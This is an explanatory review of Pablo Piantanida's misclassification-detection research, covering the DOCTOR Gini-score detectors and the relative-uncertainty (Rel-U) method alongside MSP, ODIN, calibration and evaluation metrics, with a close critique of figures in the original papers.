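# Pablo Piantanida's work on misclassification detection: DOCTOR and relative uncertainty

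## Detecting a classifier's mistakes before 2021

Misclassification detection, which some researchers call failure prediction, is the task of deciding, without the true label, whether a classifier's answer is likely to be wrong. Pablo Piantanida, who works on information theory and machine learning, is the last author of two papers that propose methods for it. *DOCTOR*, by Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2021), computes a score from all the probabilities a classifier outputs. *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection*, by Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), describes a score based on which classes a classifier confuses, as learned from examples.

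Piantanida joined CentraleSupélec, an engineering school near Paris, in October 2007, according to its profile *Juan-Pablo Piantanida*. He was working there and at the CNRS, France's national research organisation, when DOCTOR appeared. The later paper lists his affiliations as the International Laboratory on Learning Systems and Mila, the Quebec AI institute, both in Montreal. Mila's page *Pablo Piantanida* now lists him as director of the laboratory and says he is still a professor at CentraleSupélec.

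Both methods address a classifier's inability to decline to answer. A classifier trained on ten kinds of object will give one of those ten labels to any picture, even a blurred one or a picture of something else. A detector computes a score for each answer and rejects those on the wrong side of a threshold, so that a person or another system can deal with them. A stricter threshold catches more mistakes but also rejects more correct answers. Most of the research concerns which score to use.

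### From raw scores to probabilities

The last layer of a neural classifier produces one raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function turns these into a soft prediction, a list of probabilities that sum to 1:

p(class k) = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_k is the logit of class k, and T is the temperature, which is 1 by default. Suppose the logits for an image are 4 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for truck. At temperature 1, the soft prediction is 72% cat, 27% dog and 1% truck. At temperature 2, it flattens to 57%, 35% and 8%, and at very high temperatures all three values approach one third. Cat keeps the highest probability at every temperature, so the classifier's answer doesn't change.

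Temperature can change the order of two images, which matters to a detector because it works by ranking answers. For example, one image might have logits 2, 0, 0 and another 10, 8.8, 0. At temperature 1 their highest probabilities are 79% and 77%, so the first looks slightly safer. At temperature 4 they are 45% and 55%, so the second looks safer. The second image has one close rival class and one very distant one, and a higher temperature raises the probability of the distant one. With only two classes, the order cannot change.

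A network's confidence, meaning its highest class probability, can be close to 1 even when its prediction is wrong. This is partly because the softmax uses an exponential, so small additions to a logit produce large changes in the probabilities. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%.

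Training adds to the problem. A network usually learns by reducing a penalty, the negative log-likelihood, that shrinks as the probability of the correct class grows. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that once a network gets nearly all its training examples right, it can still reduce the penalty by pushing those probabilities higher. They observed this in a 110-layer network learning CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27%, but the penalty rose because the network's probabilities were becoming less reliable. A more recent example of overconfidence is the ten-class image classifier in *ShiftGuard* (2026), which had an average confidence of 98.1% on 1,000 images but got 92.4% of them right.

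### Calibration and unfamiliar inputs

Overconfidence of this kind is a failure of calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. If a calibrated classifier makes 100 predictions at 80% confidence, about 80 should be right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after predictions are grouped into bins by confidence. Guo and colleagues typically found gaps of 4 to 10 percentage points. Their remedy, temperature scaling, fits a single temperature on labelled examples held out from training. On CIFAR-100, it reduced the 110-layer network's calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3% without changing any of its answers.

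Good calibration does not by itself make mistakes easy to find. A classifier that assigns 90% confidence to every answer and is right nine times out of ten is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish the wrong answers from the right ones. Conversely, a classifier whose probabilities are all far too high can still assign higher confidence to every right answer than to any wrong one.

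Improving calibration sometimes makes a classifier's mistakes harder to detect. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2023) found that several popular calibration methods reduced overconfidence partly by lowering confidence on correct answers, so that it overlapped more with confidence on wrong ones. The paper adds that a suitable training strategy can improve both calibration and failure detection. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) likewise argues that calibration can help to detect failures in certain tasks. A low calibration error is therefore weak evidence of whether a detector works well or badly.

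Out-of-distribution detection, another related task, aims to detect inputs of a kind that the classifier was not trained on, such as a street scene shown to a classifier of animals. The classifier's answer to such an input is usually wrong, so this task overlaps with misclassification detection. But classifiers also make many mistakes on ordinary inputs. In *ShiftGuard*, the most common errors were 67 dogs labelled as cats and 66 cats labelled as dogs. The network was trained on both classes, so a perfect out-of-distribution detector would accept all of these images.

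### The highest probability as a baseline

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the highest value in the soft prediction, as a simple score for both tasks. They showed that right answers tend to have a higher MSP than wrong ones. A randomly chosen right answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 97% of the time on handwritten digits, 93% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 87% on CIFAR-100. It did so 82% of the time on film reviews, where the classifier had to tell praise from criticism. They did not claim that the MSP was a good estimate of the chance of being right, and the wrong answers on CIFAR-10 had an average MSP of 80%.

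Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, called the maximum softmax probability (MSP) "softmax response", as does the DOCTOR paper. They noted that the score had been known informally among neural-network researchers for years, and that it only needs to rank answers coherently, whatever its absolute values. They contributed a procedure for choosing the threshold so that the error rate on accepted answers stays, with high probability, below a limit that the user sets. On CIFAR-10, their network got about 6.5% of the test images wrong without any rejection. With a limit of 1%, it still answered about 79% of them. They also tried a score that needs more computation, which runs the network many times with random parts switched off and measures how much the output varies. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, when each method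 accepted 60% of the images, the error was 10% with MSP and more than 20% with the alternative.

Nearly a decade later, Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, still call MSP the standard failure predictor. They also explain that, because MSP is a single number from the end of the network, it largely misses unusual internal features that leave the confidence unchanged, and so fails to flag confident mistakes.

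There is a theoretical reason why such a crude score is hard to beat. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) described the best possible rule for rejecting answers. Suppose the true probabilities for an image are 70% cat, 25% dog and 5% truck. The answer "cat" is then wrong with probability 30%, however that 30% is split between dog and truck. The chance of error for the most likely answer is always 1 minus its probability. If rejecting an answer is a fifth as bad as making a mistake, the best policy is to reject whenever the highest probability is below 80%.

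Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, showed that the result does not depend on assigning a penalty to rejection. One can instead limit the error rate and accept as many answers as possible, or fix the share of answers to accept and minimise the errors among them. The optimal rule has the same form in each case, and any score that ranks the inputs in the same order does equally well. These results assume that every mistake is equally bad. If some are worse than others, the rule has to weight them by severity.

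If the soft prediction gives the true probabilities, no other score is better than MSP at minimising errors. Another score can do better only if errors in the probabilities change the ranking of inputs. This can happen even when the classifier is calibrated in the ordinary sense. If a classifier gives every input 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, its probabilities are correct on average but wrong for nearly every individual input. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed in 2000 that Chow's rule is not optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes.

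Real networks only estimate these probabilities, which leaves room for improvement. Only experiments can show how much, and using more of the soft prediction may not help much. *ShiftGuard* compared MSP with entropy, which measures how spread out the whole list of probabilities is, and the two ranked the test images almost identically.

### ODIN

The best-known attempt to improve on MSP before DOCTOR came from out-of-distribution detection. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) introduced ODIN, a four-step method that works on an already trained network.

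1. Run the image through the network and compute the soft prediction at a high temperature. In the paper's main example T is 1,000.
2. Compute the gradient of the logarithm of the highest probability with respect to the image. This gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that would raise that probability.
3. Move every pixel a small fixed distance ε in that direction. This is the input perturbation.
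4. Run the altered image through the network at the same temperature, take the highest probability and compare it with a threshold.

The perturbation is adapted from adversarial examples, which are tiny changes to an image that fool a network by lowering the probability of the correct class. ODIN instead raises the probability of the class the network predicts, so it needs no label. The logarithm of the score rises by roughly ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Liang and colleagues found that this sum tends to be larger for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, even when both start with the same score, so the perturbation widens the gap between their scores.

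When the temperature T is large, the score depends almost entirely on the average distance between the top logit and the others, and that distance tends to be greater for familiar images. The benefit of raising T levels off above about 100.

Liang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and tested it with unfamiliar images cropped from another collection. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar images, MSP wrongly accepted 34.7% of the unfamiliar ones, and ODIN 4.3%. ODIN barely improved on MSP when the unfamiliar images resembled the familiar ones. When the network was trained on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and the other 20 served as unfamiliar images, the share wrongly accepted was 84.1% with MSP and 81.1% with ODIN.

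That harder test is closer to misclassification detection, where the images to reject come from classes the network has learned. ODIN's headline results are therefore a poor guide to how well it detects ordinary mistakes. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) found that ODIN and several other out-of-distribution methods were generally worse than the MSP baseline at predicting failures.

With temperature 1 and no perturbation, ODIN gives the same score as MSP. Tuning ODIN over a range that includes this setting can therefore at least match MSP on the tuning data, though not necessarily on new data. The perturbation requires the network's gradients, which are unavailable from a service that returns only probabilities.

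### Measuring a detector

Suppose a classifier has labelled 1,000 images, 900 correctly and 100 wrongly, and a detector has given each answer a score.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the detector ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one. The example contains 90,000 such pairs, so a detector that orders 81,000 of them correctly has an AUROC of 90%. Guessing gives 50%. The figures above for Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline are AUROCs. The measure averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use, so papers usually add a figure for one threshold.

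Granese and colleagues report the false rejection rate (FRR) at a 95% true rejection rate (TRR). They set the threshold so that the detector rejects 95% of the classifier's wrong answers, then measure the share of right answers it also rejects. Suppose the classifier gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones. If the detector rejects 162 of the right answers when it rejects 95 of the wrong ones, the FRR is 162 out of 900, or 18%.

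Dadalto and colleagues use the false positive rate (FPR) at a 95% true positive rate (TPR), where a "positive" is an answer that the detector accepts as right. If a classifier gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, the threshold is set so that the detector accepts 855 of the right answers. If it also accepts 30 of the wrong ones, the FPR is 30%.

| | FRR at 95% TRR | FPR at 95% TPR |
|---|---|---|
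| Wrong answers rejected | 95 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Right answers rejected | 162 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
| Reported figure | 18% | 30% |
| Accepted answers that are right | 99.3% | 96.6% |

The two papers' percentages can't be compared directly, even though lower is better on both measures. Both columns of the table could describe the same detector at two thresholds. The strict threshold catches nearly every error and rejects 257 answers in all, while the lenient one rejects only 115 and misses 30 errors. An FRR of 18% in the DOCTOR paper is therefore neither better nor worse than an FPR of 30% in the paper on relative uncertainty.

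## DOCTOR, 2021: a score from the whole soft prediction

DOCTOR takes the rule an ideal detector would use if the true probabilities were known, and replaces the unknown quantity in that rule with one computed from the soft prediction. Federica Granese and Marco Romanelli contributed equally as first authors. Their co-authors were Daniele Gorla, Catuscia Palamidessi and Piantanida.

### The ideal detector

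Let f(x) be the class that the classifier names for an input x. The true probability that this answer is wrong is

Pe(x) = 1 − P(f(x) | x)

where P is the real probability of each label given the input, not the classifier's estimate of it.

Granese and colleagues treat the inputs as a mixture of two groups, those the classifier gets right and those it gets wrong. A detector can fail by rejecting a right answer or by accepting a wrong one. They show in Proposition 3.1 that the rates of these two failures add up to at least 1 minus the total variation distance between the groups. That distance is 0 if the two groups have the same distribution, in which case no detector beats guessing, and 1 if they never overlap.

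The detector that reaches this limit rejects x when x is more likely among the wrong answers than among the right ones. By Bayes' rule, this is the same as rejecting x when Pe(x) / (1 − Pe(x)) exceeds a threshold. If a classifier is wrong on 10% of its inputs, the sum of the two failure rates is smallest when the detector rejects every answer with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. The rule keeps the same form at other thresholds, and Chow's rule also has this form.

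Even this ideal detector makes mistakes. Granese and colleagues applied it in a simulation where they knew all the distributions, with a threshold that rejects an answer only if it is more likely wrong than right. The detector rejected 6% of the right answers and accepted 74% of the wrong ones.

In practice Pe(x) is unknown. A data set usually has one label for each image, so nobody can count how often the classifier's answer is wrong across many labels for the same image. Training a separate network to recognise errors is also difficult, because a good classifier makes few errors to learn from. Granese and colleagues therefore assume that no extra labelled data are available.

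### Two substitutes for the true error probability

The obvious substitute for Pe(x) is the classifier's own estimate, 1 minus the MSP. The second substitute uses every probability in the soft prediction. Define

g(x) = Σ_k p_k²

where p_k is the probability that the classifier gives to class k. The Gini score is 1 − g(x). If one draws two labels at random according to the soft prediction, it is the chance that they differ. It is 0 when one class has all the probability, and largest when all classes have equal shares. For a soft prediction of 72% cat, 27% dog and 1% truck, g is 0.59 and the Gini score is 0.41, while 1 minus the MSP is 0.28.

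DOCTOR consists of two detectors, each with a threshold γ:

- D-alpha rejects when (1 − g) / g > γ.
- D-beta rejects when (1 − MSP) / MSP > γ.

Dividing by g or by the MSP doesn't change how either detector ranks its inputs, so D-alpha ranks them by Gini score and D-beta by MSP. The later software library `detectors` implements DOCTOR as the Gini score alone, with a temperature of 1 and no input perturbation by default.

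The theoretical case for the Gini score is Proposition 3.2, which bounds the true error probability:

(1 − √g) − Δ ≤ Pe ≤ (1 − g) + Δ, with Δ = 2√(2 KL(P ‖ p))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the classifier's probabilities p are from the true probabilities P. It is 0 when they match.

The proof first shows that Pe differs from 1 − MSP by at most Δ. It then replaces 1 − MSP with 1 − √g and 1 − g, which it always lies between, and this widens the bounds. The bounds based on MSP are therefore tighter, and the proposition gives no reason to prefer D-alpha to MSP. If the classifier's probabilities for the cat image were exactly right, the first step would give an error probability of 28%, whereas the proposition only places it between 23% and 41%.

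The bounds also become very loose when the predicted probabilities are somewhat wrong. Suppose the true probabilities for the same image are 60% cat, 39% dog and 1% truck, so the chance of error is 40% and Δ is 0.52. The proposition allows any chance of error from 0 to 93%, while the first step of the proof alone allows any from 0 to 80%.

Nobody can compute Δ for a real image, because it depends on the true probabilities. Granese and colleagues argue that Δ should usually be small if the classifier's average negative log-likelihood is small, and they give an inequality that links the two. The inequality is too weak to support this for the networks they tested. When a classifier is wrong, it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so the negative log-likelihood for that input is at least 0.69. A network that is wrong 5% of the time therefore has an average of at least 0.035.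 At that level, the inequality can guarantee a Δ below 1 for no more than 72% of inputs. A Δ of 1 already makes the bounds on Pe meaningless, so the case for D-alpha has to come from experiments.

### Where the Gini score and MSP disagree

Consider two soft predictions over three classes.

| Soft prediction | MSP | Gini score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.560 |
| 0.55, 0.45, 0 | 0.55 | 0.495 |

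D-alpha ranks the first as more suspect because its probability is more spread out, while MSP ranks the second higher. If the probabilities were accurate, the first answer would be wrong 40% of the time and the second 45%, so MSP would have the right order. D-alpha can do better only if the classifier makes more errors than the MSP implies on inputs whose remaining probability is spread over many classes.

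The two scores can differ only slightly in how they rank confident answers. With ten classes and an MSP of 95%, the Gini score lies between 0.095 and 0.097, no matter how the classifier divides the other 5%. D-alpha can reverse MSP's order between this answer and another only if their MSPs are within about 0.1 percentage points of each other. At an MSP of 60%, the Gini score can range from 0.48 to 0.62. If nine other classes share the remaining 40% equally, D-alpha even ranks the answer as more suspect than an even split between two classes. But an accurate and overconfident network gives few answers with an MSP this low, so the two detectors would probably perform almost equally on it.

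### Adding a perturbation

Granese and colleagues tested DOCTOR in two settings. In the totally black-box setting, the detector has only the soft prediction. In the partially black-box setting, it can also apply temperature scaling and use the network's gradients to perturb the input.

The perturbation for D-alpha is

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ log((1 − g) / g))

This changes every pixel by ε in the direction that makes the answer look more suspect, and the detector then scores the altered image. D-beta uses its own ratio in the same way. At the same temperature, D-beta's perturbation is the exact opposite of ODIN's, because it lowers the highest probability. The paper's appendix confirms the direction by describing a search for the small change that most increases the detector's value. The last line of the appendix's derivation, which relates the formula to ODIN's score, has a sign error.

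A perturbation that increases doubt improves detection if it raises the scores of wrong answers more than those of right ones. Histograms for TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, are consistent with this. Without the perturbation, the scores of right and wrong answers overlapped about as much under DOCTOR as under MSP. With it, right answers clustered at the low end of D-alpha's range and wrong answers towards the high end.

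### The experiments

The tests used pre-trained networks and seven data sets. Four contain images (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and SVHN, which has photographed house numbers). The other three contain text for sentiment analysis, taken from IMDb film reviews, Amazon reviews of fashion and Amazon reviews of software. The table gives the results in the totally black-box setting. FRR here means FRR at 95% TRR.

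| Data set | Classifier's accuracy | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, D-alpha | FRR, MSP | FRR, D-alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 93.8% | 94.0% | 18.2% | 17.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78% | 86.9% | 87.0% | 40.5% | 40.6% |
| TinyImageNet | 63% | 84.9% | 84.9% | 45.8% | 45.8% |
| SVHN | 96% | 92.3% | 92.3% | 38.6% | 38.6% |
| Amazon fashion | 85% | 87.4% | 89.7% | 50.1% | 27.1% |
| Amazon software | 73% | 67.3% | 68.8% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
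| IMDb | 90% | 83.7% | 84.4% | 61.7% | 54.2% |

D-alpha and MSP perform almost equally well on images. The only large differences are on text, and the figures for D-beta give strong reason to doubt those differences, as explained below.

The partially black-box results are better for DOCTOR. They cover only the image data sets, because the text classifiers gave access only to their final probabilities.

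| Data set | FRR, ODIN | FRR, D-alpha | FRR, D-beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 18.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40.7% | 35.7% | 36.7% |
| TinyImageNet | 45.3% | 43.3% | 45.1% |
| SVHN | 40.7% | 36.6% | 38.4% |

The network classified about 9,500 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly. At the same rate of caught errors, D-alpha rejected roughly 430 fewer correctly classified images than ODIN did. AUROC improved less, by about one percentage point on each data set. In their abstract, Granese and colleagues report a reduction in false rejections of up to 4%, which refers to the improvement from adding the perturbation. On CIFAR-10, the perturbation lowered D-alpha's FRR from 17.9% to 13.9%.

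Most of the improvement on the two CIFAR sets seems to come from the perturbation rather than from the Gini score. D-beta ranks inputs by MSP, yet with DOCTOR's perturbation it also clearly beat ODIN on both sets. It did slightly better than D-alpha on CIFAR-10. On TinyImageNet and SVHN, D-alpha had an additional advantage of almost two points.

Granese and colleagues tried 11 temperatures, from 1 to 1,000, and 24 perturbation sizes (ε), from 0 to 0.004, for both DOCTOR and ODIN. They had no tuning set, and for each method they reported the one setting that gave favourable results on average, using it for all the data sets. D-alpha used a temperature of 1 and an ε of 0.00035, and D-beta used a temperature of 1.5 with the same ε. ODIN used a temperature of 1.3 and an ε of 0, so the "ODIN" in the table is MSP with a slightly higher temperature and no perturbation.

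Since the experiments used only test data, the authors must have picked these values by looking at test results, which probably makes the detectors look slightly better than they are. The bias should be modest, because one setting had to work for four data sets and ODIN was tuned the same way. But anyone repeating the procedure on a new classifier would need labelled examples, which the method supposedly doesn't require.

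Two other methods from out-of-distribution detection did worse on CIFAR-10 in the partially black-box setting. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's logits lie from each class's average in the training data, had an FRR of 44.6%. The energy score, which is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits, had an FRR of 34.7%. A fuller version of the Mahalanobis method that also uses the hidden layers had an AUROC of 49.5%, no better than guessing. It was trained to detect errors using artificially altered images, which evidently did not resemble the network's ordinary mistakes.

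Granese and colleagues also mixed unfamiliar images into the test data. When one in five of the inputs to reject came from iSUN, a collection of photographed scenes, and the rest were CIFAR-10 errors, D-alpha had an FRR of 14.0% and ODIN 17.2%. When half came from iSUN, D-alpha had 15.1% and ODIN 16.1%. With CIFAR-100 and the same half-and-half mixture, ODIN was slightly better, at 56.8% against 57.8%. D-alpha's advantage shrank as the share of unfamiliar images grew. In tests with only unfamiliar images to reject, for which each method had different settings, neither was consistently better.

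### Figures that contradict the algebra

Some of the published AUROCs for D-beta and MSP cannot be right. D-beta's ratio, (1 − MSP) / MSP, always falls as the MSP rises, so the two methods put any set of inputs in the same order. AUROC depends only on that order, so without perturbation and at the same temperature, their AUROCs must be equal. But Granese and colleagues report 68.5% for D-beta and 93.8% for MSP on CIFAR-10, and 84.2% and 86.9% on CIFAR-100.

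D-alpha must also tie with MSP when there are only two classes. If the higher probability is p, the other is 1 − p, and the Gini score is

1 − p² − (1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p)

This always falls as p rises from one half to 1. The second probability adds no information, because the first determines it.

In the paper's two-class simulation, Granese and colleagues drew 5,000 points from each of two overlapping round clouds, trained a small network on 6,700 of the points to tell the clouds apart, and repeated this for eight random splits. With the narrower clouds, D-alpha and MSP both had an AUROC of 70%, as the algebra requires. With the wider clouds, the reported figures are 78% for D-alpha and 70% for MSP. Granese and colleagues attribute the difference to MSP discarding useful information when the distributions are smoother, but with two classes there is no such information to discard.

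The likely cause is how the paper calculated the AUROC. An exact calculation sorts the scores and needs no choice of thresholds, but the paper used evenly spaced thresholds between the lowest and highest score. Its appendix shows how much the number of thresholds affected the AUROC on CIFAR-10 in the totally black-box setting.

| Thresholds tried | D-alpha | D-beta | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69.8% | 50.0% | 75.7% |
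| 100 | 85.1% | 61.8% | 88.0% |
| 1,000 | 91.3% | 66.5% | 92.5% |
| 10,000 | 93.7% | 68.5% | 93.9% |

Evenly spaced thresholds work badly here because a confident network's scores cluster at one end of the range. Many right answers and some wrong ones then fall between two neighbouring thresholds, and the calculation ranks them equally. The ratios in D-alpha and D-beta stretch the range at the doubtful end, which leaves fewer thresholds for the confident answers. This may not be the full explanation, because D-beta's AUROC rose by only two points between 1,000 and 10,000 thresholds and was still 25 points too low. The code may also have mishandled images whose highest probability rounds to exactly 1.

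The problem also affects the comparison between D-alpha and MSP. On CIFAR-10, their FRRs were 53.1% and 28.9% with 1,000 thresholds, but 18.4% and 18.0% with 10,000. D-alpha has the higher AUROC on CIFAR-10 in the main results, 94.0% against 93.8%, but MSP is ahead in the last row of the table above, so a difference of 0.2 points is too small to mean anything here.

The large gains on text are probably errors of the same kind. IMDb reviews have only two classes, positive and negative, so D-alpha and MSP must tie, but the reported FRRs are 54.2% for D-alpha and 61.7% for MSP. D-beta is equivalent to MSP for any number of classes, so those two should also tie on the Amazon reviews. Yet D-beta's reported FRR is 26.3% on fashion reviews, against 50.1% for MSP, and 73.2% on software reviews, against 86.6%. D-alpha's results are almost the same as D-beta's on both sets, so its apparent advantage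 over MSP is not evidence for the Gini score.

The gains from perturbation look more reliable. On CIFAR-10 in the partially black-box setting, D-alpha's FRR was 13.8% and ODIN's 18.3% with 1,000 thresholds, and 13.9% and 18.4% with 10,000. Perturbation also changes how the inputs are ranked, so no algebraic identity rules out an improvement.

### Limits that the authors acknowledge

Granese and colleagues call choosing the threshold γ the most important obstacle. The formulas do not give the value that will catch, for example, 95% of a particular classifier's mistakes. Finding it requires labelled examples that the classifier has not trained on, which they say are often too expensive to collect. DOCTOR also uses only the soft prediction, not the network's hidden layers. Granese and colleagues planned to extend it to those layers and to investigate combining D-alpha with D-beta.

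## Relative uncertainty, 2023 to 2024: learning which classes are confused

DOCTOR treats all pairs of classes alike and learns nothing from a classifier's past mistakes. Relative uncertainty (Rel-U) learns a weight for each pair of classes from labelled examples. It rates an answer as more uncertain when the classifier splits its probability between classes whose pair has a large weight. Eduardo Dadalto, Marco Romanelli and Georg Pichler contributed equally to the work. With Piantanida, they presented it at a NeurIPS workshop in 2023 and published the full paper at ICLR, another machine-learning conference, in 2024.

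### What the Gini score leaves out

In his January 2024 talk *Decoding Misclassification Errors through Model Prediction Diversity*, Piantanida listed three open problems with DOCTOR. Its statistical limits were unknown, it performed poorly with many classes, and it could not use validation samples, meaning labelled examples held out from training. He presented Rel-U as an answer to the last problem, a way to improve DOCTOR using examples of right and wrong answers.

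Dadalto and colleagues object to both the Gini score and entropy because neither depends on which classes share the probability. A prediction of 70% cat and 30% dog gets the same score as one of 70% cat and 30% truck, even if the classifier often mistakes dogs for cats and never mistakes trucks for cats.

They also object that both measures are low for every confident answer, including wrong ones. A wrong answer with 99% confidence has a Gini score of about 0.02. Rel-U directly accounts for which classes are involved, but only partly solves the problem of confident errors.

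### Rao's measure of diversity

The formula behind Rel-U comes from the statistician C. Radhakrishna Rao. His *Diversity and Dissimilarity Coefficients*, a 1980 technical report published as a journal article in 1982, defined the diversity of a population as the average difference between two individuals drawn at random. The researcher chooses a measure of difference that suits the problem.

Ecologists use the measure to compare communities of species. Oksanen (2024) explains in *Rao Standardization* that a community of closely related species counts as less diverse than one whose species are dissimilar. Leinster and Cobbold argue that a realistic measure of biodiversity should reflect the differences between species as well as their relative abundances.

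Dadalto and colleagues apply Rao's formula to a soft prediction. Draw two labels at random according to the classifier's probabilities, look up the weight for that pair of labels, and take the average over all possible draws:

s(x) = Σ_i Σ_j d_ij p_i p_j = p D pᵀ

Here p is the soft prediction written as a row, and D is the uncertainty matrix, whose entry d_ij is the weight for classes i and j. If every pair of different classes has a weight of 1, the score is the chance that the two labels differ, which is the Gini score. DOCTOR's D-alpha is therefore a special case of Rel-U.

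Rao's approach requires someone to choose the differences in advance, whereas Rel-U learns them. Although the paper calls d a distance, its learned values tend to be large for similar classes, such as cats and dogs, because the classifier confuses them. An ecologist would instead assign a small difference to two similar species.

### How Rel-U learns the weights

The method starts by running the classifier on a tuning set and sorting its soft predictions into right and wrong answers. It then looks for the matrix D that minimises

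L(D) = (1 − λ) · (average score of right answers) − λ · (average score of wrong answers)

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the wrong answers count relative to the right ones. Minimising L pushes the scores of right answers down and those of wrong answers up, subject to four constraints:

- Each class has a weight of 0 with itself, so an answer with all its probability on one class scores 0.
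- No weight is negative.
- The matrix is symmetric, so mistaking a cat for a dog counts the same as mistaking a dog for a cat.
- The sum of the squared weights is at most a constant K. Without this limit, one could keep lowering L by multiplying all the weights by a larger number.

The problem has an exact solution, so there is no need for gradual training:

d_ij = (1/Z) · max(0, λ W_ij − (1 − λ) R_ij)

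W_ij is the average of p_i × p_j over the wrong answers, and R_ij is the same average over the right ones. Z rescales the whole matrix to satisfy the limit K, and this rescaling does not change how the detector ranks inputs.

The solution takes this form because each weight contributes separately to L. Raising a pair's weight helps only if the two classes share more probability on wrong answers than on right ones, after accounting for λ. Pairs that don't meet this condition get a weight of 0. For pairs that do, the limit on the squared weights makes it best to set each weight in proportion to the excess shared probability.

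If no pair has an excess, the whole matrix is 0, and Dadalto and colleagues use the Gini score instead. This always happens when λ is 0. They also suggest setting λ to the classifier's accuracy on the tuning set, which would remove the need to tune λ.

A detector based on Rel-U should reject answers that score above a threshold. The published formula reverses the inequality and flags answers that score at or below the threshold as errors. Piantanida's slides give the correct rule, which classifies those low-scoring answers as right.

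### An example with three classes

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and truck, and λ is 0.5. Every wrong answer in the tuning set has the soft prediction 60% cat, 40% dog and 0% truck, and every right answer has 80% cat, 10% dog and 10% truck.

| Pair | Average product, wrong answers | Average product, right answers | Half the difference | Weight before scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
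| Cat and truck | 0 | 0.08 | −0.04 | 0 |
| Dog and truck | 0 | 0.01 | −0.005 | 0 |

Only the weight for cat and dog is above zero, and scaling it to 1 simplifies the arithmetic. A new answer of 70% cat and 30% dog then scores 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, with the 2 because the pair is counted in both orders. An answer of 70% cat and 30% truck scores 0. DOCTOR gives both answers a Gini score of 0.42, and MSP gives both 0.7.

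Dadalto and colleagues show the same effect on CIFAR-10. The network made 244 errors on the tuning set, 56 of which confused cats and dogs, and the learned matrix gave that pair a high weight.

### What the formula can miss

A classifier that never confused cats with trucks on the tuning set may still do so later. In the three-class example, an answer split equally between cat and truck scores 0, so Rel-U ranks it as safer than an answer of 95% cat and 5% dog, which scores 0.095. MSP and DOCTOR would both rank the even split as far more suspect.

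This problem can easily arise because tuning sets contain few errors. The 244 errors on CIFAR-10 included no confusion in either direction for 15 of the 45 pairs of classes. The weights of those pairs depend on the small probabilities the classifier gave their classes when it was choosing between others. CIFAR-100 has 4,950 pairs and ImageNet has 499,500, so most of their weights must be based on even less evidence.

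The weights also come mainly from errors the network makes with low confidence. The tuning labels only determine whether each answer is right or wrong, and the formula then uses the predicted probabilities, not the true class. If the network labels a dog as a cat with 99.9% confidence, that error adds at most 0.001 to the sum for cat and dog, while an error with probability split evenly between the two adds 0.25.

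For the same reason, Rel-U cannot detect a fully confident error. If d_max is the largest weight in the matrix, then

s(x) ≤ d_max · (Gini score of x)

An answer with 100% confidence has a Gini score of 0, so its Rel-U score is also 0, whatever the weights. According to the abstract, misclassified inputs can have high relative uncertainty despite low entropy. Their uncertainty can be high only in comparison with other answers. A fairly confident answer can get a higher Rel-U score than a less confident one if its small remaining probability falls on a heavily weighted class.

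With two classes there is only one weight, so without a perturbation Rel-U ranks inputs exactly as DOCTOR and MSP do.

There is also no proof that the learned matrix gives the best detector, even among detectors of this form. The matrix maximises a weighted difference between two averages, and a few very high scores can raise an average without helping to separate the other answers. In his talk, Piantanida described finding a sound theoretical link between these distances and misclassification as an open problem.

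### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Dadalto and colleagues tested two network designs, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-34, on both data sets with five training losses, which makes 20 combinations. They divided the test images into a tuning set and an evaluation set, and averaged the results over ten random seeds. They used the tuning set to choose the temperature and the size of the input perturbation for ODIN, DOCTOR and Rel-U, as well as λ for Rel-U, and MSP was the only method they did not tune.

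The table shows the results for networks trained with the ordinary loss. FPR means FPR at 95% TPR, for which lower is better.

| Network and data | FPR, MSP | FPR, ODIN | FPR, DOCTOR | FPR, Rel-U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 32.7% | 24.5% | 21.5% | 18.3% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 45.1% | 41.7% | 41.5% | 41.5% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 25.8% | 19.4% | 14.3% | 14.1% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 42.9% | 38.3% | 34.9% | 32.7% |

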